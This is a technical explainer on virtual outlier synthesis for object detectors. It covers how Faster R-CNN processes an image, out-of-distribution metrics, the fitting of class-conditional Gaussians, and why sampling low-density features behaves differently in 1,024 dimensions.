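# Virtual outlier synthesis from class-conditional Gaussians in object detectors

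## Why object detectors mislabel unfamiliar objects

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1, such as "car, 0.98". Its classes are fixed before training. In use, it will eventually be given a photograph of an object outside those classes, and it will often draw a box around the object anyway and label it as one of them. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du, Wang and colleagues presented in *VOS* (2022), trains a detector to give such boxes low confidence without showing it any unfamiliar objects.

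In this literature, an object is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a class the detector was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unknown, if it does not.

Detectors can give unfamiliar objects the wrong label with high confidence. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) ran a detector whose 20 training classes did not include elephants on a picture of elephants. It returned "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. Six years later, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) illustrated the same problem in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* with a giraffe labeled "horse", also with a score of 0.96.

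### One image through Faster R-CNN

Most of the VOS work uses Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015. Suppose its input is a frame from a car's camera showing two cars, a traffic light and a moose at the roadside.

The frame first goes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (ResNet-50 in many of the VOS experiments). The backbone produces a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. Both later stages share this map, which saves a lot of computation.

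A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over the feature map. At each position it considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, so a 1000×600 image yields about 20,000 of them. For each reference box, the network outputs a correction to the coordinates and an "objectness" score. Many of the corrected boxes land on the same thing, so the detector ranks them by score and drops any box that overlaps a higher-ranked one too much, a step called non-maximum suppression. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7. About 2,000 boxes remain, and the few hundred with the highest scores go forward as proposals. The name "objectness" is slightly misleading because the network learns the score from labelled objects of the known classes, so an unfamiliar object such as the moose may not get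 a proposal.

*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) introduced the second stage. Proposals differ in size, but the classifier takes an input of fixed length, so the detector divides each proposal's part of the feature map into a 7×7 grid and keeps the largest value in each cell. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (2016) follows this step with two fully connected layers, each with 1,024 outputs. The outputs of the second layer form the region feature, which is the basis for everything VOS computes.

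From the region feature the detector computes two things. One is a set of class scores f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each known class plus one for "background". Each is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The other output is a refined box, given as four numbers for each class. Finally, the detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, usually the one that gives the best accuracy on the known classes, and applies non-maximum suppression again within each class. For our frame, that leaves two cars, a traffic light and, quite possibly, a moose mislabeled as one of the known classes.

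The background class only partly prevents this mislabelling. Training images contain many unlabelled objects, which the detector learns to treat as background, so it does reject some unknown objects. But in Girshick's recipe, the background examples are proposals that overlap a labelled object by between 0.1 and 0.5, so many of them are badly placed boxes around known objects. Dhamija and colleagues argue more generally that the classes outside the list are unlimited in number, so no dataset can supply examples of them all, and it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject the missing ones.

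### Confidence far from the training data

Du and colleagues open with an example in which a Faster R-CNN model trained on driving scenes confidently labels a moose on the road as a known class. They attribute this to ordinary training, which gives the network no signal about unknown objects. The loss rewards a high score for the right class on each known object, but it has no term for regions of feature space that contain no training objects, so training does not directly control the scores there.

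Unfamiliar objects tend to produce high confidence. For two classes, ignoring constant offsets, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the region feature's components, so doubling the feature vector doubles the gap. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. The classifier therefore becomes more certain as features move outward from the data, when it should become less certain. In a two-dimensional example from Du and colleagues, a three-way classifier fitted to three round clusters of points is overconfident across wide regions that contain no points.

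Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result for networks built from the usual layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Multiplying almost any input by a growing factor makes the network's confidence in some class tend to 1, under a very mild condition on the weights. They add that a reject option, such as a background class, does not fix this problem.

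The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. A photographed moose also may not be "far away" in the relevant sense. Its region feature may be close to those of a known class, as the elephants' features presumably were to the cows'. An unknown object can thus get a confident wrong label either because its feature lies in empty space where the scores are high or because it lies near a known class, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

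### The question asked about each box

Given a box b that the detector has already predicted in an image x, VOS must output the probability that the box holds an object of a known class. This is written p(g = 1 | x, b), where g = 1 stands for ID and g = 0 for OOD. A threshold turns that probability into a decision. Lee and colleagues frame the same task statistically. They assume that the box holds a known object and reject that assumption only if the box's score would be unusually low for one.

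Judging a whole image as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" is a different problem from judging each object, and it suits street scenes poorly. Our frame contains two cars and a moose, so either label would be wrong for part of it.

Finding every unknown object is a different and harder task than recognizing that a predicted box contains one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection, which looks for predictions that do not belong to the known classes, from open-set object detection, which tries to locate the unknown objects themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) notes that an OOD score applies only to boxes that the detector predicts, so it cannot flag a moose that never gets a box. Du and colleagues state that producing boxes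 for unknown objects is not their focus.

The names are not always used this carefully. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that these fields share most of their ideas and differ mainly in how they test their methods. Open-set recognition usually holds back some classes of a dataset as the unknowns, whereas OOD detection usually takes its unknowns from a different dataset. VOS follows the usual OOD practice, taking its known classes from BDD100K or Pascal VOC and its unknown objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages.

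Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gathered 100,000 40-second driving videos from the United States for *BDD100K*, by day and night and in all weathers, and labelled one frame of each with boxes. The ten classes are pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign, so every animal is an unknown object to a detector trained on this dataset.

Pascal VOC is an older collection of general photographs with boxes for 20 classes, including person, car, sofa, bottle, horse and cow. Du and colleagues trained on 16,551 of its images and tested on 4,952.

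### FPR95, AUROC and mAP

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections on in-distribution (ID) images and 100 on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and a method gives each detection a score, where a higher score means more familiar. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the scores take only six values.

| Score | Detections on ID images | Detections on OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 0 |
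| 0.70 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0 |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better. It is the share of OOD detections that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID detections pass. Here the threshold is 0.60, and 10 + 30 = 40 OOD detections pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID detection scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD detection. With 100 detections of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. The 70 ID detections at 0.90 each outscore 90 OOD detections, for 6,300 pairs. The 25 at 0.60 each outscore 60, for 1,500 pairs, and the five at 0.20 outscore none. AUROC is therefore 7,800 / 10,000, or 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

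AUROC can change while FPR95 stays the same. If the ten OOD detections at 0.95 dropped to 0.65, AUROC would rise to 85%, but FPR95 would stay at 40% because all ten would still pass the threshold.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so readers should check which one a paper uses before comparing results. Du and colleagues use the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD examples as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID examples wrongly flagged when the method catches 95% of the outliers. For the table above, that figure would be 100%, because catching 95 of the OOD detections requires flagging all scores up to 0.95, which includes every ID detection. AUROC is the same under either definition.

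Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector still detects the known classes, which neither of the other numbers measures. A method that improved FPR95 but severely reduced mAP would be of little use on the road. To compute mAP, an evaluator ranks the detections for each class by confidence and marks as correct those that overlap a labelled object of that class closely enough. For example, if there are two labelled cars and three "car" detections, of which the first and third are correct, precision is 1/1 when the detector has found the first car and 2/3 when it has found the second. The average of these, 0.83, is the average precision for cars, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all known classes. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision curve and how much overlap they require.

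### Training on outliers, real and invented

If the trouble is that training never includes unknowns, the obvious remedy is to include some. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for image classifiers and called it outlier exposure. Alongside the labelled images, the classifier trains on a second collection of images that belong to none of its classes, and the loss gains a term:

loss = (classification loss on known images) + λ × (cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction on outliers)

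The new term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so training lowers its confidence on the outliers. The weight λ was 0.5 in the vision experiments. Training this way also improved detection of other kinds of outliers. On unseen test datasets, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and from 64.9% to 92.2% for one trained on the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes.

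The second collection, of outliers, has to be varied and contain none of the known classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers from only ten classes, the CIFAR-10 classifier did clearly worse than with 30, although going from 30 to 50 added almost nothing. Du and colleagues object that collecting and cleaning such data can be prohibitive. I think detection makes the cleaning harder, because a photograph of a moose on a road is likely to have a car in it.

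So researchers began to create artificial outliers, but the early results were discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. They also tested outliers from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce images. These raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to only 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

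Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) came much closer to the performance of training with real outliers. Du and colleagues trained one detector on Pascal VOC with real outliers from OpenImages and another with synthetic outliers, then tested both on MS-COCO. AUROC was 90.18% with real outliers and 88.70% with VOS. That gap of about 1.5 points comes from a single comparison, and synthetic outliers don't have to be collected.

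A synthetic outlier can be an image or something more abstract. Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to add unusual objects to street scenes. They needed a second model to check the results because the generator sometimes added another car instead of the requested object, such as a penguin. Du and colleagues created virtual outliers as synthetic region features instead of images. Each consists of 1,024 numbers, compared with 1.8 million for a 1000×600 colour image.

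## Fitting a Gaussian to each class of region features

Inventing a feature that no known object would have requires a description of the features that known objects have. Du and colleagues assume that the region features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian, which is densest at its mean and thins out along a bell curve in every direction. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which records how widely each of the 1,024 numbers in a feature varies and how each pair of them varies together.

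### Means, tied covariance and Mahalanobis distance

Write h_i for the region feature of object i, N_k for the number of objects in class k, and N for the number in all classes. The estimates are:

μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_i h_i, summing over the objects of class k

S = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ, summing over the objects of every class

The mean of each class is subtracted from its features before pooling, so S measures the spread within classes and excludes the differences between class means. Suppose each feature were one number instead of 1,024, with three cars at 2, 4 and 6 and three traffic lights at 9, 10 and 11. The class means are 4 and 10. The variance is 2.67 for the cars and 0.67 for the lights, and the tied variance is the average of the two, 1.67.

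Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature lies from a class mean in units of this spread:

D_k(h)² = (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

When the feature is a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the class mean. A feature at 12 is 2 away from the traffic lights' mean, and the tied standard deviation is 1.29, so the distance is 2 / 1.29 = 1.55.

When a feature vector has many dimensions, its Mahalanobis distance from the class mean depends heavily on direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite the squared distance as a sum over the directions in which the features vary independently. Each term is the squared displacement in that direction divided by the variance, so a given displacement adds most to the distance in directions where known objects barely vary. For example, a displacement of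 1 adds 100 in a direction with variance 0.01 and 0.25 in a direction with variance 4.

The density of class k's Gaussian at h is a constant times exp(−D_k(h)²/2), and the constant is the same for every class because the classes share S. A feature vector is therefore improbable for class k exactly when its Mahalanobis distance from μ_k is large, and VOS uses this to pick its outliers.

Kimin Lee and colleagues had already proposed using the same model for OOD detection in 2018. Their method scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean and requires no retraining. Variants still appear regularly, and *MahaVar* (2026) starts from the same tied covariance.

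### Estimating half a million numbers from a queue

Region features change throughout training because the network that computes them changes. Recomputing them for every object at every step would be too slow, so Du and colleagues keep a queue of recent features for each class. Each queue holds 1,000 features for Pascal VOC and 300 for BDD100K, where some classes have few labelled boxes. At each step, the features of newly seen objects replace the same number of old ones.

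Because the queues are of equal length, every class has the same weight in S, however rare it is on the road. New car features quickly replace the 300 entries in their queue, while the queue for trains may still hold features from a much earlier state of the network. The estimate does not adjust for this difference in age.

The covariance is much harder to estimate than the means. A symmetric 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 524,800 free entries, and BDD100K's ten queues together hold at most 3,000 vectors to estimate them from.

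At these lengths, the classes have to share one covariance matrix, even if their true covariances differ, because a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse. Once their mean is subtracted, 300 vectors span at most 299 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the matrix would have zero variance in at least 725 directions. Even 1,000 vectors per class would be too few. Pooling all ten BDD100K classes gives up to 2,990 degrees of freedom, which is enough.

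An invertible covariance matrix can still be a bad estimate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction and the 3,000 vectors were independent, the estimated variances would range from about 0.17 to 2.5, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. For Pascal VOC's 20,000 vectors, the range would be about 0.60 to 1.5. The underestimated variances distort a Mahalanobis distance the most because it divides by them.

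The usual safeguard adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, which borrows from Du and colleagues' released script for image classifiers (not the one for detectors), adds 0.0001 to every variance. This guarantees that the matrix has an inverse even if some component of the feature is zero for every object in the queues, but it does little about noise in variances much larger than 0.0001. *MM++* (2026) applies a stronger correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which moves all the variances towards their average by an amount calculated from the data. The pytorch-ood code produces no outliers until every queue is full, so one rare class can delay outliers for all the others.

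Du and colleagues varied the queue length on Pascal VOC:

| Objects per class | Vectors in all 20 queues | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 77.04 | 68.42 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 79.96 | 59.77 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 80.20 | 57.80 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 77.68 | 66.85 |
| 600 | 12,000 | 81.99 | 57.32 |
| 800 | 16,000 | 82.26 | 51.43 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 83.41 | 54.69 |

Longer queues generally help, as one would expect from a better estimate, but the improvement isn't steady. AUROC falls by 2.5 points between 200 and 400 objects, and FPR95 is best at 800. Du and colleagues don't report the spread for these rows. In their main experiment, AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three runs, so the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

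In the first row, which uses 50 objects per class, subtracting the 20 class means from the 1,000 vectors leaves at most 980 independent directions, so S cannot be inverted without adding a stabilising constant. The detector still reached 77.04%, which suggests that VOS can tolerate a very poor covariance estimate. BDD100K's 3,000 vectors would fall between the second and third rows.

However, the "OOD" images in this experiment were Pascal VOC validation images with speckle noise, so they still showed familiar objects such as cars, sofas and cows. The table therefore measures how well the method detects noise, and a different queue might be best for detecting unfamiliar objects.

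Results depend on when in training the outliers are added, as well as on the length of the queue. Du and colleagues wait until two-thirds of the way through training, because the early features do not separate the classes well enough to fit Gaussians to them. On the same noisy images, starting at iteration 2,000 of 18,000 gave an AUROC of 78.55%, compared with 83.22% for iteration 10,000 and 83.41% for iteration 12,000.

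Du and colleagues also fitted the Gaussians to features from one layer earlier, which likewise have 1,024 numbers per object, this time with COCO as the source of unknown objects. On BDD100K, using the earlier layer raised FPR95 from 44.27% to 49.66% and lowered AUROC from 86.87% to 86.08%. On Pascal VOC, FPR95 rose from 47.53% to 50.24% and AUROC fell from 88.70% to 88.24%. Only the BDD100K difference in FPR95 is clearly larger than the variation between runs. They attribute the worse results to earlier features discriminating less well between classes. That is plausible, but classes can be well separated without their features following a Gaussian distribution.

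### Are the features Gaussian?

Formal tests tend to reject the assumption that features are Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to a network trained on handwritten digits, using 5,000 values of the correct class's score for each digit. The test rejected normality for all ten digits, although its statistic, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was between 0.983 and 0.998. With that many samples, a test can detect departures too small to matter. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) makes the same point about multivariate tests on high-dimensional image features. It is more useful to ask how large the departures are and which part of the assumption they affect.

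Fitting one Gaussian to each class assumes that the class forms a single cluster, but buses seen from the front and from the side might form two. The fitted mean would then fall between them, so the Gaussian would have its highest density where there are no buses, and an unknown object whose features fell there would look typical. Du and colleagues support their model with a two-dimensional UMAP map of ten Pascal VOC classes. UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the map can show that classes are separate but not that their shapes are Gaussian.

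In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested for double peaks in six networks trained or evaluated on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They examined what remains of each feature after removing its main directions of variation. For ResNet-50, the test flagged 5.4% of classes, about what chance could produce at the 5% level they used. For three other networks, the share was between 22% and 24.4%. Allowing several clusters per class didn't help much, and it didn't match a nearest-neighbour method, which makes no assumption about shape, at telling the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on any network. So a single cluster per class looks like a tolerable simplification, at least for ResNet-50 classifiers.

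The shared covariance is harder to defend, because pedestrians presumably vary more than traffic lights, so it will be too tight for pedestrians and too loose for traffic lights. In the earlier one-number example, the feature at 12 is 1.55 standard deviations from the traffic lights' mean using the shared standard deviation, but 2.45 using the traffic lights' own. An outlier that seems far enough from one class may be well inside another class's real range.

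*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance in ImageNet classifiers. The score is the squared relative difference, averaged over directions and classes. It was 0.26 for SwinV2, a transformer, and 0.05 for another transformer trained with a recipe called augreg. The square roots of these scores show that a class's variance typically differed from the shared value by about 51% in the first network and 22% in the second.

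Giving each class its own covariance can help or hurt. Shin and Kim compared shared and separate covariances for detecting a classifier's mistakes. Separate covariances raised AUROC from 0.728 to 0.748 for a transformer whose features were nearly Gaussian, but lowered it from 0.712 to 0.703 for ResNet-50. They attribute the drop to overfitting of heavy tails.

Those tails are the largest departure Shin and Kim found, and they matter for a method that looks for improbable features. A tail is heavy if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, as they might be if the training set contained many half-hidden or badly lit cars. The usual measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian. The median class had 1.04 in ResNet-50 and 2.07 in the transformer Swin-B, but only 0.12 in ViT-B/16, also a transformer. A Student's t distribution with an excess kurtosis of 1 puts nearly 20 times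 as many values beyond four standard deviations as a Gaussian does. Real objects of a known class can therefore have features to which the fitted Gaussian assigns very low density.

The fit also cannot be exact, because the region feature comes out of a ReLU and none of its 1,024 numbers is ever negative. A Gaussian fitted to these numbers puts some probability on negative values, which the detector can't produce. Histograms in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) show that features from a ResNet-50 classifier look like the positive half of a Gaussian.

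All these measurements come from image classifiers, and the features of a detector may behave differently. The closest evidence from a detector is in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023). They computed likelihoods under VOS's Gaussians for Pascal VOC objects, background patches and synthetic outliers. The Gaussians separated the three groups much less well than their own replacement, a normalizing flow (a learned density model). *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), which shares authors with VOS, calls the Gaussian assumption "strong and restrictive" and does without it.

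### Feature length

Müller and Hein attribute much of the trouble to the length of the feature vector. In high dimensions, samples from a Gaussian vary very little in length. With 1,024 independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector has a length between 30 and 34. The samples they drew from Gaussians fitted to SwinV2 features also had tightly concentrated lengths, while the lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes.

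This distorts the Mahalanobis score. In SwinV2, long features received large distances and short features small ones, whether or not the object was known, so unknown objects with short features were classed as known. Plain black images are an extreme case because they barely activate the network. Softmax confidence has the opposite weakness because it grows with feature length.

To fix this, they divide every feature by its length before fitting the Gaussians. Across 44 ImageNet models, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved. One exception was a standard ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. For another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, it fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Even with the same architecture, whether the Mahalanobis score is usable can thus depend on how the model was trained.

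Janiak and colleagues found a similar dependence on training in a range of pretrained models. They made the amount of normalization adjustable by dividing each feature by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the feature unchanged, and a β of 1 scales it to unit length. The best β differed between models, and they chose it using only known data. Du and colleagues describe VOS as fitting its Gaussians to features at their original length.

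### A failed score and useful outliers

Du and colleagues tried Mahalanobis distance as an OOD score on a Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC, and it failed almost completely. With COCO as the source of unknown objects, its FPR95 was 96.46%, slightly worse than the 95% expected from random scores, and its AUROC was 59.25%. VOS draws its outliers from the same kind of Gaussian but reached an FPR95 of 47.53% and an AUROC of 88.70%.

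Most of that gap comes from using a different score, not from the Gaussians. VOS discards the Gaussians after training and scores each box by its energy, which it computes from the class scores. With the energy score, a detector trained without any outliers already had an FPR95 of 56.89%. Changing the score therefore accounts for about 40 of the 49 points between the Mahalanobis score and VOS, and the remaining 9 came with VOS training.

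Scoring and sampling also use the covariance in opposite ways. A Mahalanobis score divides by the variance in each direction, so a variance that is six times too small gives that direction six times too much weight. Sampling multiplies random numbers by the standard deviations, so the same error shrinks the sample's displacement by a factor of about 2.4, in a direction where the displacement would have been small anyway. A covariance estimate can therefore be too inaccurate for scoring and still yield reasonable samples, which may be why VOS worked with a queue of only 50 objects per class.

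A score has to rank nearly every known object above the unknown ones, but a training outlier only has to lie where the detector should be unsure. Fairly crude outliers seem to be enough for this. When Du and colleagues used plain Gaussian noise, not fitted to any class, AUROC on COCO was 85.98%, less than three points below VOS.

None of this explains why the score did so badly on Pascal VOC. It did far better on BDD100K, and on CIFAR-10 image classification its FPR95 was 37.08%, close to the energy score's 33.01%. Kimin Lee and colleagues' original method also alters the input image slightly to sharpen the score. Du and colleagues had to switch this step off because they could not pass gradients through the detector's region cropping. Feature length is another possible cause, because the contrastive ResNet-50 failed so completely before normalisation. Repeating the Pascal VOC test with normalised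 features would be an easy way to check.

VOS's good results are therefore weak evidence that region features are Gaussian. The failed score casts doubt on where the virtual outliers lie, though it does not show that they are useless. Du and colleagues describe them as close to the boundary of each class, but the Gaussian that defines this boundary barely separated Pascal VOC objects from unknown ones.

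## Sampling improbable features as virtual outliers

At every step of the outlier stage of training, VOS draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density. This vector should lie at the edge of the class's distribution but still resemble the class a little, because it was drawn from that distribution.

### Ten thousand draws per class

Du and colleagues define the virtual outliers of class k as draws from its Gaussian whose density is below a threshold ε, which should be small enough to put them "near class boundary". In practice, one step runs as follows:

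1. Draw 1,024 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and call this vector z.
2. Compute v = μ_k + Lz, where L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = S. The vector v then follows the Gaussian of class k.
3. Repeat until there are 10,000 vectors, and compute the density of each.
4. Keep the t vectors with the lowest density and discard the rest. Du and colleagues use t = 1.

For Pascal VOC's 20 classes, this means drawing 200,000 samples per step and keeping 20. For BDD100K, it means drawing 100,000 and keeping 10. The kept samples go directly into the detector's last layer, which computes class scores for them as it would for any region feature.

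The rank t replaces ε because a good ε is very hard to choose in advance. A density in 1,024 dimensions depends heavily on the scale of the features. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the density at a typical draw would be about 10⁻⁶³¹, and with 0.1 it would be about 10³⁹³, both outside the range of ordinary floating-point numbers.

Using logarithms solves the storage problem, but the threshold is still hard to choose. The natural logarithm of the density differs by only about 88 between a typical draw and the least likely of 10,000. If every standard deviation grew by 9%, the log density of every draw would also fall by about 88, since 1,024 × ln 1.09 ≈ 88. Features change throughout training, so a threshold that accepted one draw in 10,000 at one point could later accept half of all draws, or none.

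The pytorch-ood code still contains a disabled line that compares the log density with a fixed threshold. The active code instead ranks the draws and picks those with the lowest density, although according to the documentation it picks those with the highest. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) reuses the VOS sampler and also takes the least likely of several draws because ε is unknown.

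A threshold on Mahalanobis distance would not depend on the scale of the features, but the number of outliers would vary from step to step. If the threshold were the distance that one draw in 10,000 exceeds on average, a class would get no outlier in about 37% of steps.

### Distance in 2 and in 1,024 dimensions

*Right-Sizing Confidence*, a summary of VOS for general readers, compares the sampling step to drawing an ellipse around each class and picking a point close to the ellipse. A short calculation shows that this description, though fair in two dimensions, is misleading in 1,024.

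Because v − μ_k = Lz, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw from its class mean simplifies to a sum of squares:

D_k(v)² = zᵀz = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₂₄²

The covariance has dropped out, so the result is the same for every class and every detector with 1,024-number features.

In two dimensions, the chance that a draw's squared distance from the mean exceeds x is exp(−x/2). This chance is one in 10,000 at x = 18.4, so the least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 4.3 standard units from the mean. A typical draw lies √2, or about 1.4, units away, so the outlier is about three times as far out.

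With 1,024 terms, the sum varies much less relative to its size. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,024 and standard deviation √2,048, or about 45. The least likely of 10,000 draws has a squared distance of about 1,200, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, but its distance is only 34.7, compared with a typical 32.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Distance of the least likely of 10,000 draws | Ratio |
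|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 |

A bigger pool would hardly change this, since the least likely of a million draws would lie at about 35.4. The direction of a draw is independent of its length, so VOS could get nearly the same outliers by drawing once per class and stretching z to a length of 34.7.

Ordinary draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian are not near the mean either. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this with a Gaussian over images whose mean is a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but samples almost never look like it because almost all of them come from a thin shell around the mean. Density is lower in the shell, but its volume is far greater than that of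 the region near the mean.

A feature can therefore be very unusual without having a low density. A vector exactly at the "car" mean would be unlike any draw from the "car" Gaussian, but VOS would rank it as the most car-like vector possible. VOS samples outliers only from beyond the shell, so it never trains the detector on vectors that are too close to the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images.

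Under the fitted Gaussian, two random cars lie about 45 units apart, and a virtual outlier for the car class lies about 47 units from a random car, only about 4% farther.

The class scores, from which the energy score is computed, differ just as little. Each class score is a weighted sum of the feature's 1,024 numbers, so it depends on how far the feature is displaced in one direction. A virtual outlier's displacement is 8% longer than a typical draw's and points in a random direction, so its component along any one direction is also about 8% larger. In the fitted model, the class scores of a car outlier therefore have the same average as those of a real car and spread only 8% more widely. Any clearer difference must come from real features that do not follow the fitted Gaussian.

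### Real objects beyond the outliers

The distances so far belong to draws from the Gaussian. For the real features in the queues, one fact holds whatever their distribution: their average squared distance is also 1,024. This follows from the definition of S:

(1/N) Σ (h_i − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h_i − μ) = trace(S⁻¹S) = 1,024

where μ is the mean of the object's own class. (Adding 0.0001 to each variance, as the pytorch-ood code does, lowers the average slightly.) *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) uses the same identity to argue that its own outliers lie farther out than real features.

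The identity fixes the average squared distance but not the spread. Suppose nine in ten of the queued features have a squared distance of 950, and the rest have 1,690. The average is still 1,024, but a tenth of the real objects lie well beyond the virtual outliers at 1,200. The average can also differ between classes. If pedestrians vary more than the shared covariance implies, their average will be above 1,024, and many of them may lie beyond 1,200.

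Even a little variation can put real objects beyond the virtual outliers. If the length of the displacement from the class mean varied by 10% from object to object, roughly one real object in five would have a squared distance above 1,200. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the features of ImageNet classifiers and found much heavier tails than a Gaussian allows in two of them, SwinV2 and DeiT3. The features of another transformer, trained with augreg, stayed close to the Gaussian. They did not test detectors, so the share of real objects beyond the outliers in a VOS detector is unknown.

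Objects that are not in the queues tend to lie even farther out, even if the features are perfectly Gaussian, because the distance magnifies errors in the estimated covariance. If the 3,000 vectors in BDD100K's queues were independent and shared one covariance, a new object of a known class would have an average squared distance of about 1,570, and nearly every new car would lie beyond the virtual outliers. With Pascal VOC's 20,000 vectors, the average would be about 1,080.

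This last effect is partly an artefact of measuring with the estimated covariance. Under the true covariance, new objects would average 1,024 and virtual outliers about 1,200, so the outliers would again lie farther out than the objects. But VOS has only the estimate, and under it a virtual outlier can look more typical of its class than a real object.

Du and colleagues support the phrase "near class boundary" with a UMAP map of Pascal VOC's "person" class, in which the virtual outliers sit close to the edge of the cluster. But UMAP adjusts for the local spacing of points, so the map is a poor guide to how far out the outliers are. It also flattens a thin shell in 1,024 dimensions into a filled patch, which gives the class an interior and an edge that it may not have. By the calculation above, a more accurate picture is two shells of nearly the same radius, one of real objects and one of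 virtual outliers, with real objects in some detectors lying on both sides of the outliers. The outliers are also too few to cover the class's boundary. VOS adds outliers for the last 6,000 steps on Pascal VOC, which makes 6,000 per class, and any two from the same class are about 49 units apart.

Later methods choose the distance directly. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) hold back some real images and measure the Mahalanobis distances of their features. They then place outliers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances, so the outliers lie farther out when the real features have heavier tails. By design, 1% to 5% of the held-out features lie beyond any given outlier.

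They also change the direction, moving away from the class mean along axes where real features vary very little. Direction matters a great deal even when the distance is the same. A VOS outlier is displaced by about 1.08 standard deviations in each of its 1,024 directions, which is not unusual for any one of them. If a squared distance of 1,100 were concentrated in a single direction, the outlier would be 33 standard deviations from the mean.

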